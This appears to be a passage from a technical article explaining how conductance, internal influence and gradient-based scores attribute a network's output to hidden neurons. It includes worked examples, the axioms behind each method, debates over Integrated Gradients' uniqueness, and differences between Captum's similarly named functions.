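# Conductance, internal influence and gradient-based importance scores for hidden neurons

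## From scoring inputs to scoring hidden units

Conductance, internal influence and gradient × activation score the importance of hidden neurons, the intermediate quantities that a neural network computes between its input and its output. They grew out of attribution methods, which divide a network's output among the quantities it depends on. Researchers first applied attribution to inputs, for example to find which pixels account for a network labeling an image "fireboat". They ask the same question about hidden neurons, but these are numbers inside the network, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them.

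Researchers now often ask which hidden neurons matter in language models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on ten million text prompts to find small groups that recur in the same kind of computation. One group of six neurons raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an".

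### Units, filters and layers

An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden unit is one such activation between the network's input and output, and a layer is a set of units at the same depth.

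Networks for images arrange many of their units in filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, so it produces a grid of activations, one for each position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a much-studied image classifier, has 512 filters. A filter is therefore a group of hidden units, and its score is usually the sum of theirs. (Some papers use the word "unit" for the whole filter.)

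To study one layer, we can cut the network there and write it as two functions in sequence, F(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the input x to the layer's activations y = h(x) and g maps those activations to the output. The output here is a single number, such as the score for one class or the log-probability of one word. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls such a cut a slice. The cut must cross every path from input to output, because g receives only y.

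A very small network makes this concrete. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h(x_1,x_2) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\big), \qquad g(y_1,y_2) = 3y_1 - y_2$$

For the input (1, 1) the activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The simplest way to score inputs comes from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the partial derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these derivatives as scores. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass. They took absolute values, kept the largest across each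 pixel's colour channels, and drew the result as a "saliency map". Input saliency has since become a general term for such scores, whether or not they are plain gradients.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no importance, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. This is called saturation, where the output depends on a quantity but its gradient with respect to that quantity is near zero at the input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes it as a flattening of the model's output around the input.

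Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients along the whole way to the input instead of only at the end. It needs a starting point, the baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For images the usual choice is a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. IG then follows the straight line from x′ to x, with α running from 0 to 1, and gives input i the score

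$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) describes the method more plainly as moving from baseline to input in small steps, multiplying the gradient by the step each time, and adding up the products. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

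Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a case with two inputs that interact. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The line between them consists of the points (α, α). The derivative of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

By the same calculation, IG₂ = 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, which matches the output's rise from 0 to 1. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each input, so multiplying each gradient by its input value gives a total of 2, twice the actual change.

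That the scores add up is no accident of the example. The property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The chain rule explains why the IG scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F, and integrating each term separately gives that input's IG score. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%, and they advise checking the total against F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two disagree.

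Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the product function is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes along the line, so IG gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the whole 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both attributions as valid because they correspond to different comparisons. The choice of baseline can still cause problems. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the black pixels of a blackbird therefore receive no credit for its recognition.

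### Why score hidden units

For the small network above with baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1. The 2 is a net figure, because x₁ raises the output by 3 through the first hidden unit and lowers it by 1 through the second. Scores for the inputs alone cannot show these opposing effects, and a deep network has many of them.

Hidden units can also correspond to things that pixels cannot. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) contrast saliency maps, which concern where in an image the evidence lies, with the study of units, which concerns what the network detects there. They compared the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier with a catalogue of visual concepts. The filters matched 51 object classes, including airplanes, although the training labels named only types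 of scene. Leino and colleagues also examine hidden units because the same concept falls on different pixels in different images. A ranking of pixels therefore seldom carries over from one image to the next, whereas a hidden unit that responds to the concept is the same unit in every image.

Bau and colleagues then used ablation to test which filters the classifier depended on. Ablation means replacing an activation with a fixed value, leaving the rest of the network alone, and measuring how the output changes. They set filters to zero and measured how accurately the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing scores 50%. Removing the four most important filters, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Instead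 of zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the unit's activation on a reference input, and others use an average.

Ablation is the most direct test of a unit, but it takes a separate run of the network for each unit and each input. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in the feed-forward part of each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all. Removing them one at a time on ten million prompts would take more than four trillion runs. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the amount of computation ablation requires as the reason for using an approximation. Gradients take far less computation, because a single backward pass yields the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden unit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, describes the usual practice of narrowing down a large set of candidates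 with gradients, then checking the top-ranked ones with interventions such as ablation.

### Why activation alone is a poor score

Ranking hidden units by their activations takes even less compute, because it needs no backward pass. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object that a ReLU activation is never negative, although the unit may raise or lower the output depending on the weights that follow it. In the small network, the second unit has the larger activation, 2 against 1, and lowers the output by 2. Ranking by activation puts this unit first but doesn't show the direction of its effect.

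This happens in real networks too. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters one by one in a film-review sentiment classifier and found that the positive and negative effects largely cancelled on most inputs. The correlation between activation and ablation effect was only 0.19. In an image classifier it was 0.07, but that figure covers only ten top-ranked filters per image, and such a narrow selection tends to weaken any correlation.

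Even in the many current language models whose units can take negative values, the sign of an activation does not determine which way the output moves. A more basic problem is that a unit can be very active even if nothing later in the network uses it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with grammatical number. Suppose a neuron fires strongly for "keys" and weakly for "key". It detects the plural, but it matters for choosing the right verb only if its signal reaches the output. A useful score therefore needs both the difference in activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to the contrast, and the gradient, which measures how much the output depends on the neuron.

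Leino and colleagues compared average activation with a gradient-based score as ways to choose important units from a 4,096-unit layer of VGG16. They kept only the chosen units, set the rest to zero, and measured how many images of a given class the network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images, compared with 21% for the best subset chosen by activation and 71% for the best chosen by the gradient-based score. The best activation-based subset beat the full network in all five classes they report. However, subsets chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to match the full network, while those chosen by the gradient-based score could match it with as little as 1%.

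Shilov and colleagues score each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by multiplying its activation by the gradient, then build groups from the highest-scoring neurons. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed their ablation tests in at least one layer, compared with about 3% for a random baseline.

### Three meanings of importance

If activation is not a good measure of a hidden unit's importance, there are three alternatives in the literature. The first is the unit's share of the output change, which is the part of the change from F(x′) to F(x) that passes through the unit. The second is the output's sensitivity to the unit, or how much the output would shift for a small change in the activation. The third is the effect of removal, which is the difference in the output after the unit is ablated.

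Sensitivity, share and effect of removal can differ even in the small network. The sensitivities of its two units are 3 and −1, the weights in g. The shares are 3 and −2, because the first unit has moved by 1 and the second by 2. The effects of removal are also 3 and −2, but they match the shares only because g is linear and the activations at the baseline are zero. In a deep network g is not linear, so all three can differ.

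In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance, which measures a hidden unit's share as the part of the IG attribution that flows through it. The same year, Leino and colleagues defined internal influence, which measures sensitivity as the gradient with respect to a unit, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Removal has no single founding paper. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) connects unit ablation with pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its least important parts, and cites work on pruning from 1988. Gradient × activation, which estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero without doing so, was already customary when Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with it.

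All of these shortcuts rely on gradients, so they may share the known weaknesses of input gradients. Does an important hidden unit score near zero where g is flat? How much do the scores depend on the baseline and the path from it to the input? Which methods find the units that ablation shows to be important? What can we learn from a ranking of hidden units that we can't learn from a good saliency map of the input?

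## Conductance: importance as a share of the output change

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive conductance by tracing each input's IG score through one layer and crediting each unit with the part that passes through it. These parts add up to the input's full IG score, because the input can affect the output only through that layer.

### Splitting the IG score by unit

Let x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) be the point that IG has reached on its straight line, and let yⱼ = hⱼ(x) be the activation of unit j. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is a sum over the units:

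$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Putting this sum into the IG formula splits the score of input i into one term per unit. The term for unit j is its conductance for input i:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(h(x(\alpha))\big)\;\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha$$

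The formula combines how far the input moved, how strongly the unit responds to the input, and how strongly the output responds to the unit. It multiplies the two derivatives at each point of the path, then averages the products. A point therefore contributes to the unit's conductance only if the unit responds to the input and the output responds to the unit at that point.

Adding up these terms over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

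$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues use the total to judge how important a unit is, and the conductance for single inputs to explain what the unit does. For a filter, they add up the conductances of its units.

The small network from the previous section has units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and output 3y₁ − y₂. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the conductances are:

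| | First unit | Second unit | IG score of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total conductance | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the units' shares, and they add up to the output's rise from 0 to 1.

They always do, because the order of summation doesn't matter. Summing the table over units first gives the IG scores, which add up to F(x) − F(x′) by the completeness of IG. Summing over inputs first gives the total conductances. The two grand totals must agree:

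$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

Conductances sum to the same total at every layer, so adding those from two successive layers counts the same change twice. The proof also requires the neurons to form a complete cut. The neurons of one feed-forward block in a transformer do not, because a residual connection carries information around the block. Their conductances sum only to the part of the change that flows through them.

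*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that completeness also requires F to be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The original IG paper assumed only that F is differentiable at almost every point of the input space, which isn't enough. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets that weaker condition but has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under the path condition for Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds some fixed limit.

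### The argument for counting shares

A layer with a single unit is a good test of an importance score because the whole change in the output has to come through that unit. Suppose the unit computes y = −x, the output equals y, and x moves from 0 to 1. The output falls by 1, and the conductance is −1. Internal influence is +1, which Dhamdhere and colleagues regard as the wrong sign. It includes the gradient of the output with respect to the unit but ignores the decrease in the unit's own value.

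Gradient × activation can get the size wrong. Let y = x and let the output be ReLU(y − 1). At x = 1.1 the output has risen by 0.1, which is also the conductance, while gradient × activation is 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues put the input slightly below 1 in their version of this example, but the gradient there is zero, so the example works only above 1.)

Both examples rest on the assumption that a score should account for the change in the output. The +1 is fine for someone who wants to know what would happen if the unit's activation rose a little further.

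Another advantage of conductance is that a unit's score doesn't depend on how the network computes everything else. Let F = x₁x₂, with one unit copying each input, and let the input move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each unit then has a conductance of 1/2. If two units that each compute √x₂ replace the second unit, and g multiplies all three activations, the function and the first unit stay the same. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference backwards through the network, lowers the first unit's score from 1/2 to 1/3. Its conductance stays at 1/2, because the other two activations still multiply to α at every point (α, α) of the path. The two new units each have a conductance of 1/4.

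Not everyone accepts that importance scores should add up to the output change. Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* recommends IG for measuring how strongly features in neighbouring hidden layers interact. One reader commented that completeness is unnecessary and that the derivative at the baseline should not matter. The reply was that scores without some such constraint hardly count as attributions. If the reader is right, much of the case for conductance fails, because the one-unit examples and the axioms below all depend on completeness.

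### Total conductance as a path through the layer

Shrikumar and colleagues found a simpler form of total conductance. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation of each unit changes along with the inputs. Write yⱼ(α) = hⱼ(x(α)) for unit j's activation at point α. The chain rule gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side also appears in the formula for total conductance, once we move the sum over inputs inside the integral. Substituting the left-hand side for it gives

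$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The individual inputs no longer appear in the expression, which has the same form as IG with the layer's activations in place of the inputs. These activations move from h(x′) to h(x), usually along a curve because h is not linear.

The shape of the curve affects the result. Take a single input x that moves from 0 to 1, two units y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output g = y₁y₂. Both activations start at 0 and end at 1, but the second stays at 0 until x reaches 1/2. The conductances are

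$$\mathrm{Cond}^{1}=\int_{1/2}^{1}(2\alpha-1)\,d\alpha=\tfrac14,\qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{2}=\int_{1/2}^{1}\alpha\cdot 2\,d\alpha=\tfrac34$$

The second unit gets more credit because it rises only when the first is already high. If the activations moved in a straight line between the same start and end values, each unit would get 1/2.

In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral. The algorithm is:

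1. Interpolate the inputs. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps n, and compute the points x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) for k = 0, 1, …, n.
2. Run the network on each point and record the activation yⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ of every unit in the layer.
3. For k = 1 to n, run one backward pass from the output to the layer, which yields the gradient with respect to every unit.
4. Multiply each unit's gradient by the unit's step, yⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.
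5. Add up the products for each unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(h(x^{(k)})\big)\,\Big(y_j^{(k)}-y_j^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

With four steps, the network in the last example gets scores of 0.375 and 0.875, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the scores are 0.255 and 0.755, and the total is 1.01. Comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′) therefore shows whether n is large enough, as it does for IG.

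The algorithm above saves computation by avoiding the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every unit with respect to every input, which the original formula needs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a layer of 4,096 units, the Jacobian has more than 600 million entries at each point of the path. It is also slow to compute. A backward pass gives the derivatives of one number with respect to everything before it, so the full table takes a separate pass for each unit, or about 205,000 passes for 50 steps. The algorithm needs only 50 passes because it gets the combined effect of all inputs on a unit by subtracting one recorded activation from the next.

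Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation "didn't scale very well", so they limited one experiment to 100 images. The shorter formula still needs more computation than a method with a single backward pass. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds for the formula with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with 14 seconds for gradient × difference. Their code processed one image at a time, and they expected better batching to reduce the gap.

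The shortcut loses the breakdown by input, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting a unit. Lundstrom and colleagues recover part of it by measuring how much of each unit's conductance comes from one patch of an image. At each step, they move only the pixels in that patch a little further, record how much every unit changes, and multiply these changes by the gradients as before. This takes only one more run of the lower part of the network per step and avoids computing the Jacobian.

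### What the axioms establish

Dhamdhere and colleagues also defend conductance with axioms, which are properties that any score for hidden units should have. Linearity requires that if g is a weighted sum of two functions, the scores for g are the same weighted sum of their scores. Insensitivity requires a score of zero for any unit on which g doesn't depend. Completeness is the same property as for IG, applied to the units of one layer.

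Conductance satisfies all three. Differentiation is linear, g has zero gradient everywhere with respect to a unit it doesn't depend on, and we have already proved completeness. A unit whose activation never changes along the path also scores zero, however strongly the output would respond to a change in it.

Their Theorem 1 shows that only weighted averages of hidden-layer path methods satisfy the three axioms. A hidden-layer path method integrates the gradient of g along a path from the baseline's activations to the input's activations. The path may depend on the input, the baseline and h, but not on g. The theorem excludes activation, gradient × activation and internal influence, because none of them satisfies completeness.

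Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this for bounded discrete domains, where activations take whole-number values inside a large box and differences between neighbouring grid points replace derivatives. Linearity and insensitivity force a unit's score to be a weighted sum of the changes in g as that unit moves by one grid step, with weights that cannot depend on g. Completeness then makes the weights form a flow, in which one unit leaves the baseline's activations and arrives at the input's activations, with nothing lost at any point in between. By a standard result, any such flow is a weighted average of paths. Dhamdhere and colleagues omit the continuous case, which they expect to need heavy functional analysis and to have little practical relevance.

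Theorem 1 does not select a path, because the three axioms are satisfied both by a straight line through the activations and by the curve that conductance follows. To argue for the curve, the paper adds a fourth axiom, partition consistency, which excludes any single path that ignores h. This axiom applies only to networks whose inputs and units fall into matching separate groups, and the paper acknowledges that proving uniqueness would take another axiom. It calls its choice, sending IG's straight line through h, "arguably the most natural". The 2018 preprint states that it has no result showing conductance to be the unique best definition.

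### The dispute over IG's uniqueness

Conductance takes its straight-line path from IG. In support of that choice, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, completeness, insensitivity to irrelevant inputs, and implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the baseline and the input.

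The claim about path methods came from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on how to share costs. In that theorem, F is the cost of meeting several participants' demands. More demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Friedman's paths are monotone, which means that no quantity reverses direction between its baseline and its final value. The restrictions on cost don't hold for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as well as rise and whose scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false for deep networks because a non-monotone path also satisfies the axioms.

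A simple example is the product x₁x₂ with a path that starts at (0, 0), goes right, up, left and down around the unit square, then goes right and up to (1, 1). The path moves right twice while x₂ is 0, which doesn't change the product, and left once while x₂ is 1, which lowers it by 1. So x₁ gets a score of −1, and x₂ gets 2. The scores sum to 1, the total change in the product, and the other axioms also hold. But on the square, the product never decreases as x₁ increases, so no average over monotone paths could give x₁ a negative score.

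Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may receive a negative score if moving the inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. With it, averages of monotone path methods are again the only methods that satisfy all the axioms. The proof covers smooth networks, and networks with ReLU and max functions as long as the paths don't run along the points where those functions have a kink. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open the conjecture that all methods that satisfy the other axioms are averages of path methods, monotone or not. Apollo Research's argument for IG between hidden layers applies Friedman's theorem in the same way as the original paper, so it has the same gap.

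This objection does not apply to Theorem 1 of Dhamdhere and colleagues, in effect a discrete version of the open conjecture for hidden units, because it allows negative scores and non-monotone paths. Conductance requires both, since a unit's activation can rise and then fall even though the inputs move steadily along IG's line. If the activations of two units went around the square as described above and g multiplied them, conductance would give the first unit −1. The axiom that makes the theorem hold for inputs would therefore rule out conductance if we applied it to hidden units.

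The claim about symmetry is also false. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same final value, and bends otherwise. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only in the first case, so this path preserves symmetry too. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do single out IG. One set applies to monotone path methods and combines symmetry with affine scale invariance, which requires that an input's score stay the same when its units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can therefore rescale the inputs so that each one moves from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of inputs, so they must all move together, and the path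 must be a straight line.

Other axioms would favour other methods. Shapley–Shubik averages over every order of switching the inputs one at a time from baseline to final value. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that it meets all the axioms in their symmetry theorem. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally. They found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any attribution method is best for all purposes. Sarpong and Commey judge that the characterizations strengthen the case for IG, but add that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

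The mathematics justifies dividing the output change along some path through the layer, as conductance does. Conductance gets its particular path by taking IG's straight line and mapping it through h. Both choices are sensible, but they are preferences that no theorem requires.

### One name for two methods

Shrikumar and colleagues called their formula for total conductance Neuron Integrated Gradients. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), a study of models that rank search results, also uses this name for the formula for a neuron's conductance. Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, has a function with the same name that computes something else. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the function applies IG with the neuron's own activation as the output. It therefore measures how much each input contributed to activating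 the neuron and does not use the network's actual output.

Captum's Layer Conductance, documented in *Layer Attribution*, returns the total conductance of each unit in a layer and can also return the difference between the sum of these values and F(x) − F(x′). Its Neuron Conductance, documented in *Neuron Attribution*, returns the conductance of one chosen unit for each input. The table compares the methods on the second unit of the small network.

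| Method | What it computes | Score for the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, Shrikumar and colleagues | Total conductance | −2 |
| Layer Conductance, Captum | Total conductance | −2 |
| Neuron Conductance, Captum | Conductance for each input | −1 for x₁, −1 for x₂ |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, Captum | The unit's own activation, divided among the inputs | 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ |
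| Layer Integrated Gradients, Captum | Integral along a straight line between activations | −2 |

Someone who ran Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients expecting conductance would conclude that this unit supports the output, when it actually lowers it.

The source code matches the documentation. For Layer Conductance, Captum interpolates the inputs, subtracts consecutive activations and multiplies the differences by the gradients, as in the algorithm above, except that it takes each gradient at the start of a step instead of the end. This doesn't change the result in the limit of many small steps. For Neuron Conductance, Captum multiplies the output's gradient with respect to the unit by the unit's gradient with respect to the inputs, which is computationally feasible for one unit at a time.

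Layer Integrated Gradients is also confused with conductance, and this mistake is harder to notice. The two agree in the table only because the small network is linear after the cut. In the example with the output y₁y₂, Layer Integrated Gradients gives each unit 1/2, while the conductances are 1/4 and 3/4. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes conductance as an integral along a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one. Dhamdhere and colleagues may have contributed to this confusion. The ICLR version of their paper presents Shrikumar and colleagues' method as a different extension of IG that treats activations as inputs, although Shrikumar and colleagues had proved that their formula equals total conductance.

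Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals". Their integral for it incorrectly moves the activations in a straight line, but the finite sum below it is correct. They also note that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution omit conductance and instead test two similar-looking variants, IG-inputs and IG-activations. A result for "IG on neurons" may therefore not be a result for conductance, and readers can tell which method the researchers used only from the formula or the code.

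## Internal influence: importance as average sensitivity

Conductance accounts for the change from the baseline to the input. Internal influence, the averaged gradient that Leino and colleagues defined, describes how the output would respond to a further small change in a unit's activation. It uses a baseline only if the user includes one, and a layer's scores don't have to add up to a particular total.

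### Three choices and a formula

The user first chooses a slice, the cut F = g∘h, which determines the units that get a score. The next choice is the quantity of interest, the single number that F outputs. Finally, the distribution of interest, P, gives each input a probability and so determines how much it counts. The internal influence of unit j is

$$\chi_j(F,P)=\int \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(h(x)\big)\,P(x)\,dx$$

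For a finite set of equally weighted images, this is the mean of the gradients, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass per image.

The simplest quantity of interest is the score for one class. The difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible", is often more informative. Its gradient is the difference between the two scores' gradients, so a unit that raises both scores equally has no influence on it.

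Leino and colleagues tried both quantities on a photograph of a sports car, using an intermediate convolutional layer of VGG16. For the sports car score alone, the two most influential units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has. For the difference between the sports car and convertible scores, the top unit responded to the hard roof. These are a few hand-picked pictures, but they show how influence scores change with the quantity chosen. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, also used a difference, the score for "is" minus the score for "are", to study a language model that fills in missing words.

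### What the distribution changes

If P puts all its weight on one input, internal influence is the gradient at that input. If P covers the images of a class, it is the average gradient over the class, which reflects what the network generally relies on to recognise that class. If P is uniform on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, multiplying the internal influence of input feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives its IG score.

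The earlier network, with units y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(2x − 1) and output y₁y₂, gives different scores in each case. The gradient of the output with respect to each unit is the other unit's activation.

| Distribution of interest | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| The single input x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A class with two equally likely inputs, x = 0.6 and x = 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The line from x = 0 to x = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

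The conductances for the same line are 0.25 and 0.75. The first unit rises at a steady rate of 1, so its conductance equals its internal influence. The second unit stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then rises at a rate of 2. Conductance therefore gives its gradient zero weight in the first half and double weight in the second, while internal influence weights every point equally.

The distribution P matters here only because g is not linear. If the output were 3y₁ − y₂, the scores would be 3 and −1 for any P.

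### Five axioms

Leino and colleagues justify the formula with five axioms. The first three concern the influence of inputs:

- Linear agreement: in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient.
- Distributional marginality: if two models have the same partial derivative with respect to an input wherever P puts its weight, that input has the same influence in both.
- Distribution linearity: if P is a mixture of several distributions, the influence under P is the same mixture of the influences under each.

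The other two extend the measure to hidden units:

- Slice invariance: a unit's influence doesn't depend on how the cut runs through the rest of the network, provided that the unit computes the same function and the output depends on it in the same way.
- Preprocessing: if a hidden unit exactly reproduces an input from the remaining inputs, it has the influence that the input itself would have had.

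The proof for inputs starts with a distribution that puts all its weight on one point a. It compares F with a linear model whose coefficient for input i equals the derivative of F with respect to i at a. By linear agreement, the influence of input i in the linear model is this coefficient. Both models have the same derivative with respect to i at a, the only point with any weight, so distributional marginality gives input i the same influence in F. Any other distribution is a mixture of single-point distributions, so by distribution linearity, the influence of input i is the average of the derivative over the distribution.

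For a hidden unit j, we redraw the cut so that the layer contains all the original inputs plus unit j:

$$h'(x)=\big(x,\;h_j(x)\big)$$

The part after the cut now recomputes the other units from x. Unit j keeps its score by slice invariance. In the new layer, unit j acts as an extra input whose value the other inputs determine exactly, so preprocessing gives it the influence of an ordinary input. The first part of the proof shows that this influence is the average derivative.

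Linear agreement already assumes that importance means sensitivity. Suppose the output is 3y and the activation y has risen from 0 to 2. Linear agreement requires a score of 3, while completeness requires 6. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) similarly proves that, on a linear model, completeness combined with axioms of sensitivity and linearity forces the score to be the coefficient times the input. Each set of axioms therefore assumes from the start either that importance means sensitivity or that it means a share of the change in output.

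### Using only the inputs that matter

A network's behaviour is unpredictable on inputs unlike those it was built for, so distributional marginality requires that a score not depend on such inputs. IG and conductance do not meet this requirement. With a black baseline, most of their path consists of darkened copies of the picture, and the network's behaviour on an almost black photograph counts as much as its behaviour on a normal one.

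For example, suppose a hidden unit's activation y equals the input x, and all realistic inputs lie between 1 and 2. One network outputs y, and another outputs y when y is at least 1 and 5y − 4 when it is lower. The two networks agree on every realistic input, and the unit's influence over those inputs is 1 in both. But for x = 1.5 and a baseline of 0, its conductance is 1.5 in the first network and 5.5 in the second, entirely because conductance includes the gradients at inputs between 0 and 1, which never occur.

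Internal influence also evaluates the gradient only at activations that some input produces. Leino and colleagues prove that averaging over inputs gives the same result as averaging over the activations those inputs produce. A straight line between two sets of activations can pass through points that no input produces. In the network from the table above, the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (½, ½), which no input produces because y₂ is still 0 when y₁ reaches ½.

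This protection is incomplete because the axiom compares derivatives, not outputs. Suppose two units always have equal activations on real data. A network that outputs y₁ and one that outputs y₂ then agree on all of that data, but the influences are (1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) in the second. The gradient with respect to y₁ describes a change in y₁ while y₂ stays fixed, which never happens in the data. Internal influence therefore avoids points far from the data but still depends on how the network behaves at points just off the data. If the user chooses the line from a black image to the input as the distribution, the score again depends on darkened images.

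### Experts: keeping only the influential units

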